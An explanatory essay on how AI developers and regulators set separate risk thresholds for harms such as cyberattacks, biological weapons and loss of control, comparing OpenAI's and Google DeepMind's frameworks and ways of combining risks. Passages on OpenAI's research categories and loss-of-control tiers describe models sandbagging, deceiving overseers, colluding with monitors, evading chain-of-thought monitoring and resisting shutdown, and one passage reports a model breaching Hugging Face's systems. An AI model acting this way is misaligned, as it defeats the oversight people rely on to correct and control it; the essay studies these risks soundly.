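# Separate risk thresholds and red lines for different AI harms

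## What thresholds are and how they sort AI risks

In AI safety, a threshold is a limit set in advance that obliges a developer to act once a model reaches it, by testing further, adding safeguards, or stopping. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models, usually called frontier models, mostly set a separate threshold for each kind of harm, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. Regulators have largely done the same. Neither group has settled whether anyone should also weigh a model's risks together, and if so, how.

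One example is GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document that accompanied the model, rates it in three categories on a scale with two marked levels, High and Critical. Astra reaches Critical in cybersecurity and High in biological and chemical capability, but stays below High in AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up AI research. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the cyber rating means that Astra, with the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

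Suppose a regulator has to decide what to do with such a model. Its cyber rating is a reason for strict controls, but its self-improvement rating is no reason for any. The regulator could base the whole decision on the worst rating, or only match safeguards to each rating separately. The regulator could also ask whether a model that is Critical in one category and High in another is more dangerous than one that is Critical in one category and harmless in the rest. Other things being equal, it surely is, but the ratings don't show by how much, because OpenAI defines the levels differently for each category and they can't be added together.

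### From computation to harm

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines risk as the combination of the likelihood and severity of harm. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a thousand deaths therefore has the same expected toll as one certain death, but many regulators set separate limits for accidents that kill one person and accidents that kill many.

A *risk threshold* is a limit on this quantity. In US aviation, failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not be more likely than one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in ten thousand per plant-year, and as broadly acceptable below one in a million. For AI, Koessler and colleagues suggest requiring that the likelihood of cybercriminals using a system to cause a given amount of economic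 damage not rise by more than a given number of percentage points.

A *capability threshold* is a level of model ability at which the developer must add safeguards or halt. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* places a model at the Critical threshold in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that the model can find and build working exploits for unknown flaws, of all severity levels, in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention. The second is that it can devise and carry out new attack strategies against hardened targets, given only a high-level goal. Neither condition includes a probability or an amount of damage.

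A *compute threshold* is a limit on the computation used to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps). The developer must evaluate such a model, mitigate its risks, report serious incidents and secure it against theft. The US executive order in force when Koessler and colleagues wrote had a threshold of 10²⁶ operations and mainly required notification and reports.

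More computation has tended to produce more capable models, and more capable models can do more harm. A developer can measure training computation easily and knows it early, often before training starts. But it is a poor measure of harm, because computation is only loosely related to capability, and capability to harm. Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from an industry body of AI developers, points out that better algorithms can produce a dangerous model with less computation, while a compute limit may also cover large models whose abilities are benign. So a compute threshold works as a first filter for models that deserve a closer look, and both papers advise against using it for more than that.

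Capability is one step closer to harm, but it is harder to measure because evaluators have to build tests and try hard to get the model to perform at its best. Even a perfect test would not show how much damage a given skill would lead to, since that also depends on how many people want to misuse it, how competent they are and how well society has prepared. A risk estimate has to include all of these factors, and there are few past AI incidents to learn from. The relevant knowledge is also split between companies, which know the models, and governments, which hold the intelligence about attackers.

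OpenAI has since proposed a measure that belongs near the start of this chain. *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (Anews, 2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 the company called for industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human capabilities. It wants common benchmarks based partly on perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts what comes next in a text, and partly on other tests. Perplexity tracks general skill, so a single value cannot show whether that skill is more useful for virology or for contract law. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), which relays reporting by TechCrunch, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also accepts that values are hard to compare between laboratories and that the measure does not capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning.

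Koessler and colleagues do not pick one link of the chain. They want developers to set capability thresholds with the help of risk thresholds, in steps:

1. Decide how much risk is acceptable, for instance an increase of 0.01% in the risk that a malicious actor acquires a biological weapon.
2. Draw up a risk model, a map of the routes by which a model's abilities could lead to that outcome.
3. Find the level of ability at which the estimated risk would exceed the limit, and make that level the capability threshold, with safeguards that would bring the risk back down.

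The day-to-day decision then depends on the capability test, which is far less uncertain than the risk estimate behind it. The authors would let risk estimates inform these decisions but not dictate them, partly because a company that must stay under a number has an incentive to produce a low one. They also complain that developers mostly ask whether a capability *could* lead to large-scale harm, without asking how likely that is. If they are right, two capability thresholds with the same label may allow very different amounts of risk, and nobody would notice from reading them.

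### Categories, uplift, margins and red lines

A *risk category*, or domain, is a group of ways a model could cause harm that evaluators assess together. Koessler and colleagues observe that a threshold should be stricter the fewer scenarios it covers, because a narrower category makes up a smaller share of the total risk. Splitting "cyberattack" into five categories and giving each the original limit could increase the total permitted risk up to fivefold.

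An *acceptance criterion* is a rule for deciding when a risk is acceptable. Capability thresholds and risk thresholds are two kinds. Others may require the best available technology or the consent of the people at risk. Many industries combine criteria. Above an upper limit, the risk is unacceptable whatever it would cost to reduce. Between that limit and a lower one, the operator must keep reducing the risk until the cost of further measures is grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

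Many AI thresholds are based on *uplift*, which is how much using the model increases a person's chance of causing harm. People attempted cyberattacks before language models existed, so a threshold should count only the risk the model adds. Koessler and colleagues argue that uplift should be measured in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from sharks. Choosing the baseline is harder. If a developer compares its model with a world that already contains its competitors' models, the uplift shrinks, and each company can use the others' recklessness to justify its own.

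A *safety margin* is the gap a developer keeps between a model's measured capability and the threshold, to allow for error and later improvement. Developers need this gap because tests tend to understate ability. OpenAI calls its evaluations a lower bound because better prompting, further training or longer runs could reveal more capability than the testers saw. OpenAI was similarly cautious in its biological tests of Astra. A model reaches the High level in biology if it can meaningfully help novices create known severe threats. OpenAI cannot test this directly, so it uses question sets with "indicative thresholds". On one set of virology problems, the threshold was 31%, roughly the score of an expert at the 80th percentile, and Astra scored about 56%. Astra passed three of four indicative thresholds after OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers. OpenAI then applied the High rating as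 a precaution, while acknowledging that laboratory studies with real people might change the conclusion.

A *red line* rules out a use, a behaviour or an outcome whatever its benefits. A developer whose model crosses an ordinary capability threshold can usually add safeguards and continue, but adding safeguards does not make it acceptable to cross a red line.

### The Seoul commitments

The promise to define unacceptable AI risk in advance goes back to a summit in Seoul in May 2024. In the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), 16 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and China's Zhipu.ai, promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated, and not to develop or deploy a model if no mitigation could keep its risks below them. According to the UK government's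 *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, 27 nations also agreed to develop shared risk thresholds for frontier AI.

The company commitments are voluntary, and signatories may base a threshold on model capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards, the context of deployment or other factors, provided that someone can assess whether a model has breached it. The text uses the plurals "thresholds" and "risks" throughout, and it neither requires nor forbids a limit on total risk.

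The signatories promised to publish *safety frameworks*, documents that state a developer's thresholds and what it will do when a model reaches them. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) find in the *International AI Safety Report* that most frameworks concentrate on the same domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; advanced cyber capabilities; and advanced autonomous behaviour. Several developers added harmful manipulation or misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend) in 2025, and a minority cover matters such as large-scale unlawful discrimination. Unlawful surveillance and non-consensual intimate imagery get less attention. Any scheme for combining results would leave out harms that no category covers. Bengio and colleagues also note that the frameworks, unlike the rules for aviation or nuclear power, typically contain no explicit quantitative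 risk thresholds. Adding up AI risks would therefore require numbers that most developers do not yet publish.

### Three ways to combine results

If the numbers existed, two invented models might have the following annual chances, out of a million, of contributing to a disaster that kills a thousand people. Each disaster counts toward only one of the three columns of estimates.

| | Cyberattack | Biological weapons | Loss of control | Highest | Sum |
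|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 27 |
| Model B | 15 | 1 | 1 | 15 | 17 |

One method uses only the highest result. With a limit of 10 in every category, Model A passes and Model B fails. Separate thresholds work this way in practice, because one breach is enough to trigger action, regardless of near misses in other categories.

Another method limits the *sum* of the chances. If that limit is 20, the verdicts reverse, and Model A fails even though it is below the separate limit for each harm. The sum is the expected number of disasters per million years. For chances this small, it is also very nearly the chance of at least one disaster in a year, as long as the disasters don't tend to happen together.

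A limit on the total can also be more lenient than separate limits. If the limit on the total is raised to 30, the sum of the three separate limits, both models pass. Koessler and colleagues describe a similar change in the US aerospace industry, which once had separate limits of 30 × 10⁻⁶ for explosive debris, toxic release and blast during a rocket launch, and then replaced them with a single limit of 100 × 10⁻⁶ for all three combined. Any launch that met the old limits also meets the new one. A launch with a debris risk of 80 × 10⁻⁶ and almost no other risk would have failed before and passes now.

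In the remaining method, *judgement*, a panel looks at all the results and decides without a formula whether the risks together are acceptable. It might reject Model A because the three estimates rest on the same shaky assumption, or accept Model B because its cyber safeguards have held up well under attack. The AI Act requires something like this for "high-risk" systems, a class separate from general-purpose models. The residual risk from each hazard and the overall residual risk must both be acceptable. A panel can use evidence that doesn't fit into a formula, but its judgement is harder for outsiders to check, and two careful panels may disagree.

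Astra's highest result is Critical. One can judge its results together but can't add them up, because OpenAI's levels are ranks, not quantities. Much of the disagreement about thresholds is over whether being unable to add results is a defect.

### Four views

Some people would keep the thresholds separate because the categories differ in their evidence and remedies, and a total would hide which safeguard is missing. Others want to measure every risk in the same unit, such as expected deaths or economic damage, so that developers can compare the categories and, where it makes sense, add them. A third group would keep a tier for each risk but also require an overall judgement; the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to this approach. Supporters of red lines hold that some uses, behaviours and outcomes should be prohibited, and that neither low scores elsewhere nor expected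 benefits can justify them. This last view is compatible with any of the others, since a ban on a few things leaves open how to treat everything else.

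## How AI developers set thresholds for each kind of harm

The leading developers' safety frameworks resemble one another, partly because the companies borrow ideas. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) acknowledges that Meta's framework helped shape OpenAI's criteria for choosing which dangers to track, and that its paired reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet legal requirements, attributes the first proposal for policies of this kind to METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

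Much depends on how each developer fills in the details of this shared design. OpenAI explains many of its choices, including what it left out.

### How OpenAI chooses what to track

OpenAI uses one definition of severe harm for every category in the Preparedness Framework. A harm is severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. The company chose such a high level of severity so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size, and it handles lesser harms elsewhere in its safety work. The definition specifies how bad a harm must be but not how likely it may be, so it provides only one of the two parts of a risk threshold as Koessler and colleagues define the term.

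Severity alone doesn't get a danger onto OpenAI's main list. A capability becomes a *tracked category*, which OpenAI tests for at each major release, only if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

- **Plausible:** someone can trace a causal path from the capability to severe harm.
- **Measurable:** OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely follow the potential for that harm.
- **Severe:** at least one believable scenario ends in harm on the scale defined above.
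- **Net new:** people could not already cause the outcome with the tools of 2021, at the same scale or cost, or with the same kind of attacker.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm as soon as it occurs, or nobody has a feasible way to prevent it from following.

Biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement meet all five of OpenAI's criteria. The measurability criterion differs from the other four because it concerns the state of testing rather than the danger itself. OpenAI would not track even a terrible and quite likely harm if nobody knew how to test for it.

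OpenAI has a second list for such cases, its *research categories*, which includes nuclear and radiological weapons. Much of the knowledge needed to build a nuclear weapon is secret, and OpenAI concludes that it cannot fully study the risk outside a classified setting. It also points to physical barriers such as access to fissile material. If a model gave meaningful help with such weapons, OpenAI suggests tightening safeguards in consultation with the US government.

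The other research categories concern what a model might do by itself:

- *Long-range autonomy* is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a whole cyberattack, without human direction.
- *Autonomous replication and adaptation* means surviving, copying itself, resisting shutdown and acquiring resources.
- *Sandbagging* is performing differently in safety tests from how the model performs in real use.
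- *Undermining safeguards* includes deceiving overseers, colluding with the models that monitor it, or planting weaknesses in safety code.

Some of these matter mainly because they make other results less trustworthy. If a model sandbags, a low biology score is no longer good evidence that the model is weak at biology. OpenAI would then find a testing method that overcomes the sandbagging, or use a cautious upper estimate of the model's ability. If a model tends to undermine safeguards and is also High or Critical in any tracked category, OpenAI wants the argument for its safeguards to hold despite that tendency. OpenAI rates each tracked category separately, but these rules apply across all of them.

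The first version of the list, in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), had a category called "model autonomy", which OpenAI split in April 2025. Self-improvement became its own tracked category because it could make AI capabilities accelerate rapidly and in ways that are hard to follow, and because it needed different tests from the rest. Long-range autonomy and autonomous replication moved to the research list because OpenAI did not consider the scenarios behind them mature enough. OpenAI also dropped the "low" and "medium" levels because they had played no practical part in its decisions.

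### The removal of persuasion

The 2025 revision also removed persuasion. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists the policies that now cover it: the Model Spec (which describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave), restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse such as covert influence operations. OpenAI argued that persuasion did not fit its criteria and that many of the problems need society-wide solutions.

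OpenAI did not say which criterion persuasion fails. It is most likely severity, since OpenAI's explanation refers to its definition of severe harm. Persuasion would also have trouble meeting the last criterion, because a campaign that shifts opinion over several months does its damage gradually, and opponents can respond in the meantime.

Google DeepMind did the opposite five months later, when *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced a new threshold for harmful manipulation. It covers models that someone could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes settings, where this could reasonably be expected to cause additional harm on a severe scale. The change may happen over many interactions, so DeepMind evidently does not require a harm to be sudden.

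OpenAI now lists harmful manipulation, including election interference and other organised attempts to sway public opinion, as one of four risk categories in its Frontier Governance Framework. But it sets no levels for this category, calls its approach exploratory, and expects monitoring after release to do more good than testing beforehand. It is reasonable to favour monitoring, because the same persuasive message can be harmless from one sender and part of a covert campaign when it comes from a thousand fake accounts. That is a weaker reason to have no threshold, since a threshold could also trigger closer monitoring.

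### What High and Critical mean

A model reaches *High* in a tracked category when it significantly increases an existing route to severe harm. OpenAI must then have adequate safeguards before deploying the model and suitable security while developing it. A model reaches *Critical* when it creates a meaningful risk of a new kind of route to severe harm, with no ready precedent. OpenAI must then have the safeguards in place during development, even if it never plans to release the model. OpenAI applies these general definitions as follows.

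| Category | Level | What the model can do | What OpenAI requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | High | Help people with basic technical training to create known threats, compared with the tools of 2021 | High-standard security; High-standard safeguards against misuse before external release |
| Biological and chemical | Critical | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or, with the right equipment, make a regulated or new biological threat with no human involved | Halt development until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security of a Critical standard; support pandemic preparedness and better public policy |
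| Cybersecurity | High | Remove bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, by automating either whole operations against reasonably hardened targets or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | High-standard security; safeguards against misuse before external release; safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use; support for cyberdefence |
| Cybersecurity | Critical | Find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems, or carry out new attack strategies when given only a goal | Halt development until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security of a Critical standard |
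| AI self-improvement | High | Help as much as if every OpenAI researcher had a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | High-standard security |
| AI self-improvement | Critical | Fully automate AI research, as shown by a superhuman research agent or by several months of progress at five times the 2024 pace | Halt development until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security of a Critical standard |

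OpenAI's categories assume different people behind the harm. In biology, the High level covers novices, and the Critical level covers experts or a model working alone. The cyber levels mostly specify how well the target's systems are defended, and they leave the attacker's skill open. In self-improvement, the users are OpenAI's own researchers, and the danger can arise even if none of them intends harm.

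The baselines also differ. OpenAI measures help with biological weapons against the tools of 2021 and help with research against its own staff in 2024. Its example for the Critical level of self-improvement is a step as large as the one from its o1 model to o3 in only four weeks, which implies that the same step would take about twenty weeks at the 2024 pace. The High cyber level has no date and refers only to "existing bottlenecks".

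A fixed baseline date prevents a developer from discounting help that its earlier models already gave. Suppose one model takes a novice halfway to a working weapon and its successor takes the novice the rest of the way. The successor provides all of the help when measured against 2021, but only half when measured against the previous model, which might keep it below the threshold. An undated baseline allows this discounting, though OpenAI could still apply the baseline strictly.

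OpenAI's responses to the different risks are nearly identical at the Critical level but differ at the High level. Cybersecurity has the longest list of responses at High because OpenAI fears that a model with strong hacking skills and long-range autonomy could get around the restrictions and monitoring that contain it. OpenAI might then lose its ability to track and reduce every other risk. Self-improvement has the shortest list, with only security controls. This is strange, because OpenAI says it tracks self-improvement because it could make AI harder for humans to control, and security controls do little to prevent that. OpenAI treats the High level partly as a deadline for making significant progress on the safety research, operations and security it will need at the Critical level.

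*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique posted online, makes a similar complaint. It welcomes the attention to misaligned models inside the company but objects that only the cyber category triggers safeguards against them. That is true of the tracked categories, but OpenAI also lists a report on misalignment safeguards as a possible response to long-range autonomy. The report would cover any model that is High or Critical in *any* tracked category. If OpenAI consistently required it, most of the gap would close.

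### From a test result to a decision

Whether a model has reached a level depends on judgement as well as test scores. Every model the framework covers first goes through automated tests, and OpenAI compiles the results in a *capabilities report*. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, can then conclude that the model has or has not crossed a threshold, or ask for more evidence. That evidence might come from laboratory studies, outside evaluators or experts who try to get dangerous help from the model. The group considers all the evidence together, including how reliable the tests are.

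If the model has crossed a threshold, OpenAI prepares a *safeguards report*. Its staff identify the plausible ways in which the harm could happen, choose safeguards for each, and decide how to measure whether those safeguards work and how well they must work. They consider two main sources of harm:

- **A malicious user.** OpenAI might argue that the model refuses dangerous requests even when users try to trick it, that monitors would catch the user in time, or that only trustworthy people have access.
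- **A misaligned model.** Here OpenAI might argue that the model lacks the skill to cause the harm alone, that it reliably follows instructions which rule the harm out, that human and AI overseers would stop it, or that it has no access to the systems it would need.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group decides whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk and makes a recommendation. The company's leadership can accept or reject it, and a board committee oversees the decision.

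OpenAI presented the 2025 revision as a stricter account of what it means to minimise a risk sufficiently. The critique disagrees, because OpenAI does not say how confident it must be that the safeguards work, and concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". The objection is fair, because OpenAI offers its sample safeguards as illustrations and warns against treating them as a checklist, so an outsider who thinks the remaining risk is too high can't point to a number that OpenAI has exceeded. However, a team that must list each route to harm and test a safeguard against it is less likely to overlook one.

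OpenAI also allows itself to relax its safeguards in a category if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable protection. It must first confirm that this has happened and publicly acknowledge the adjustment. The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and OpenAI's safeguards must remain more protective than the rival's. These conditions limit the race to the bottom that Koessler and colleagues worry about, but standards could still fall a long way if every other developer stayed only slightly ahead of the least careful one.

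OpenAI's framework works category by category, but this clause refers to "overall risk". OpenAI doesn't explain in the clause how to estimate overall risk, or whether a lower risk in one category could make up for a higher risk in another.

### OpenAI's second framework

OpenAI published the Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May 2026 to show how it complies with laws such as California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and with the EU's Code of Practice. OpenAI (2026) says the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach. But the newer document sets a much lower bar for serious harm, which includes the risk that a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in property damage or losses, in a single incident.

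Even if "thousands" of people means only 2,000 and "hundreds of billions" means only $200 billion, the older threshold is 40 times higher for deaths and 200 times higher for money. The two documents also imply different ratios of dollars to deaths. If the two halves of each definition are treated as equivalent, the Preparedness Framework implies about $100 million per death or grave injury, and the newer document implies $20 million per death. OpenAI didn't intend either figure as the price of a life, but the fivefold difference means its definitions don't provide a single scale for comparing the two harms.

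OpenAI's new framework has three risk tiers for each of three harms: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; and loss of control. For cyberattacks and weapons, OpenAI largely reuses its existing wording, so Tier 2 corresponds to High and Tier 3 to Critical. Tier 1 covers weaker models, such as one that materially helps with known methods of attack.

The loss-of-control tiers are mostly new, and OpenAI regards them as exploratory except where they concern self-improvement. A Tier 2 model matches a human expert on long, complex tasks and can reliably avoid detection, even when someone monitors its *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. A Tier 3 model outperforms the best experts on most complex projects, works alone for long periods, and is so stealthy that monitoring cannot reliably detect or rule out an escape from human control. This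 last condition will be awkward to apply, because a model that hides its abilities well enough to belong in Tier 3 may look like a Tier 1 model in tests.

OpenAI describes its cyber tiers as measurable thresholds and says it estimates both the probability and the severity of harm in all three of these categories. But the tiers consist of verbal descriptions and examples, with no probabilities. Before releasing a model, OpenAI reviews the tier the model has reached in each category, adds a safety margin and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It must also record why it accepts the risks and which foreseeable changes would undermine that conclusion. If OpenAI shows outsiders the record, they can at least check later whether one of those changes has occurred.

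### Google DeepMind's two kinds of level

Google DeepMind calls its main thresholds *critical capability levels*, at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company mitigates that risk. When a model reaches a relevant level, DeepMind conducts a *safety case review* before external launch. This detailed analysis is meant to show that the company has reduced the risks to a manageable level.

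On 17 April 2026, DeepMind added *tracked capability levels* for some domains in version 3.1 of its framework, to help it spot less extreme risks sooner. The name is confusing because OpenAI uses "tracked" for the dangers it takes most seriously.

The addition also contrasts with OpenAI's decision a year earlier to delete its low and medium levels. OpenAI argued that a level which changes nothing is only a label. But a lower level can be useful if it prompts action, such as more frequent testing or early work on safeguards, and OpenAI itself reintroduced a lower level with Tier 1 of its governance framework.

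DeepMind and OpenAI also place the same concern in different risk categories. Both worry that a misaligned model used inside the company might interfere with its operators' attempts to correct it or shut it down. At OpenAI, High cyber capability triggers the safeguards for large-scale internal use. At DeepMind, the trigger is advanced capability in machine-learning research. Flynn and colleagues explain that such models could take undirected action and that developers are likely to build them into the development process.

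If a model were excellent at AI research but mediocre at hacking, DeepMind would review the case for its safety before using it widely within the company. OpenAI's guidelines for the self-improvement category would require only strong security at the High level. If the model were instead excellent at hacking but mediocre at research, OpenAI's internal safeguards would apply, while DeepMind's special rule for internal use would not. Either company might act more cautiously than its rules require. The rules differ because the companies drew their categories differently, and a regulator who compared only the names of the levels would miss this.

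### The unfinished rewrite

In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the Preparedness Framework again before any of its models reached the Critical level. But on 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in its unreleased model Astra. Eleven days later, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that OpenAI was rewriting the framework. By then, another unreleased OpenAI model had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

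OpenAI had already introduced some ad hoc controls. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes stricter isolation for work involving Astra and a two-week pause in one type of training for models OpenAI planned to deploy. A new monitoring system is meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour, and uses roughly a fifth as much computing power as the activity it monitors. OpenAI paused the Astra work that didn't yet meet the new security requirements and let some of the rest continue. The 2025 framework requires a halt when a model reaches the Critical level, until OpenAI has specified safeguards of a Critical standard. The August controls may have been meant to supply that missing standard, but neither of OpenAI's August posts describes them that way.

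OpenAI does not appear to have published the rewritten framework by the end of November 2026, but it has published what look like parts of one. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, argued that developers should have to document the safety of a frontier model before continuing a major round of reinforcement learning, a type of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour. The company said it was still working on a framework to codify such practices. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, groups safeguards by stage, from research through internal use to public release.

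The 30 November proposal for industry-wide limits on general ability is part of the same shift. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* suggests that permission to go beyond the first limit should depend mainly on whether people can still monitor the model. A model might fail that test without reaching the High threshold in biology, cybersecurity or any other tracked category.

These newer rules could replace the separate thresholds for each harm or add to them. For example, OpenAI could isolate every training run in the same way, whatever the model can do, and still use the model's cyber rating to decide who gets access after training.

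## The case for keeping the thresholds separate

People who want separate thresholds make practical and ethical claims. The practical claim is that nobody can yet estimate the different dangers well enough to combine them. The ethical claim is that combining them would be wrong even with perfect estimates. Better data could refute the first claim without affecting the second, so the two need separate answers.

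### Evidence from a laboratory and a simulated network

Some of the best public evidence on how much a model helps a beginner in biology comes from a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The trial recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and gave 77 of them access to leading language models and the internet, and the other 76 the internet alone. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Over eight weeks, participants worked alone in a real laboratory on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. They knew the goals but received no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

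The main measure was whether a participant completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a stand-in virus. Four of the participants with access to AI models did so (5.2%), compared with five of those without (6.6%).

The models may still have helped, because so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. In cell culture, 69% of the model users succeeded against 55% of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. Model users were also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks afterwards, they estimated that a model makes success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The 95% range was 0.74 to 2.62, so the models might have lowered the success rate or more than doubled it.

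The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests hacking much more directly. It built a simulated company network of about 20 machines and a 32-step attack on it, from first reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network and works by itself. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts and got through 22 steps on average, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The next best model averaged 16. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts.

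The network has no active defenders, and nothing penalizes the model for setting off alarms, so AISI can't say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended target. But evaluators can repeat the test whenever a new model appears. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that one full-length attempt cost roughly $85 for two of Anthropic's earlier models. The biology trial, by contrast, took more than 22,000 hours of participants' time, and developers had released stronger models before Hong and colleagues could publish. Evaluators have meanwhile moved on to harder cyber tests. Irregular, a security firm that worked with OpenAI, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on one of these tests, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

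A regulator that applied one standard of proof to both dangers would therefore handle one of them badly. If it waited for a direct demonstration, it could act on cyber risk within days but might be a year late on biological risk. If it accepted indirect evidence for both, it would ignore the better evidence available for cyber risk. In biology, indirect evidence is often all there is. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) recommends that developers combine several kinds of evaluation, but acknowledges that nobody knows which combination is enough to show that a model has crossed the threshold.

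*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) offers a way around this problem. It breaks each danger into representative scenarios, separates the harm that would happen without AI from the harm that AI adds, and uses indicators such as benchmark scores to estimate the numbers in each scenario. For cyber, the estimates also draw on public records of past incidents and on tests in simulated networks. The evidence can differ between domains as long as each calculation produces an estimate of expected harm.

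The weak point is inferring real outcomes from benchmark scores. Models already outperformed experts on some biology benchmarks before the trial. Specialists and skilled forecasters predicted that 27% of participants using a model and 12% of the others would complete the core tasks, a gain of 15 percentage points. Hong and colleagues observed no gain. A risk model built on those forecasts would have been badly wrong about mid-2025 models, and nobody knows how wrong it would be about Astra. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate, since later models and more practised users may do better.

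Larger and more frequent trials could narrow this gap. The uneven evidence is a good reason for different testing rules in each domain today, but it doesn't show that the acceptable level of harm should differ.

### What one wide estimate does to a total

Suppose experts estimate that a model's cyber capabilities will cause 8 to 12 deaths a year, and its biological capabilities 0.1 to 1,000. The total is then 8.1 to 1,012, and nearly all of that range comes from the biological estimate. If the cyber harm doubled to 16 to 24 deaths, the total would be 16.1 to 1,024, and someone who saw only the total would hardly notice. The doubling would clearly breach a separate cyber limit of 15 deaths, because even the low estimate would exceed it.

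A regulator might try to avoid the problem by replacing each range with a single number. For cyber, 10 is a reasonable choice. For biology, a common assumption is that the estimate follows a *lognormal distribution*, a bell curve on a scale where each equal step multiplies the number of deaths by the same factor. The middle value, or median, is then 10 deaths. The mean is much higher, because a small chance of a very large number of deaths pulls it up. It also depends on how much of the probability the experts meant their range to cover. With a limit of 200 deaths on the total, the verdicts are:

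| Figure used for biology | Biological deaths | Total with cyber | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 10 | 20 | Pass |
| Mean, if the range covers 95% of the probability | 158 | 168 | Pass |
| Mean, if the range covers 90% of the probability | 504 | 514 | Fail |

The experts gave the same two endpoints in every row, so whether the model passes depends on a statistical convention that most of them probably never discussed. The fairly solid cyber estimate doesn't affect the result. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) warns more generally that numerical scores can compress uncertainty and create a false sense of precision, particularly when people use them to compare domains or allocate resources.

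However, keeping the thresholds separate doesn't make the biological estimate less uncertain. A separate limit of 100 biological deaths would also fall within the range from 0.1 to 1,000, and the regulator would still have to decide what to do. One could also argue that the wide range for the total reflects real uncertainty. If biological harms might kill 1,000 people a year, a few more deaths from cyberattacks are a small part of the problem, and the regulator should spend its research budget on biology.

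Defenders of separate thresholds can accept all of this and still argue that doubt about biological risk should not delay a decision about cyber risk. Separate limits let the regulator require better cyber safeguards now while the debate about biology continues. If the only limit is on total risk, every decision has to wait for the least certain estimate or rely on a guess about it.

This is a strong argument against relying on a total alone, but a weaker one against calculating a total, because a regulator could publish it next to the separate estimates. The argument would also weaken as the biological estimate improved. If experts could narrow the range to 8 to 12 deaths, a doubling of the cyber harm would show up clearly in the total.

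### Expertise, secrets and defences

People who can judge a cyber result usually can't judge a biological one. Hong and colleagues relied on advisers in virology, biosecurity and national security, who also considered whether it was safe to publish the trial. AISI works on cyber risk with the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. Koessler and colleagues note that information about different types of risk may be held by different government departments, so regulators may find it easier to estimate the risks one domain at a time. For example, a health security agency might know how easily someone could buy dangerous materials, while an intelligence service might know which hacking groups are looking for new tools.

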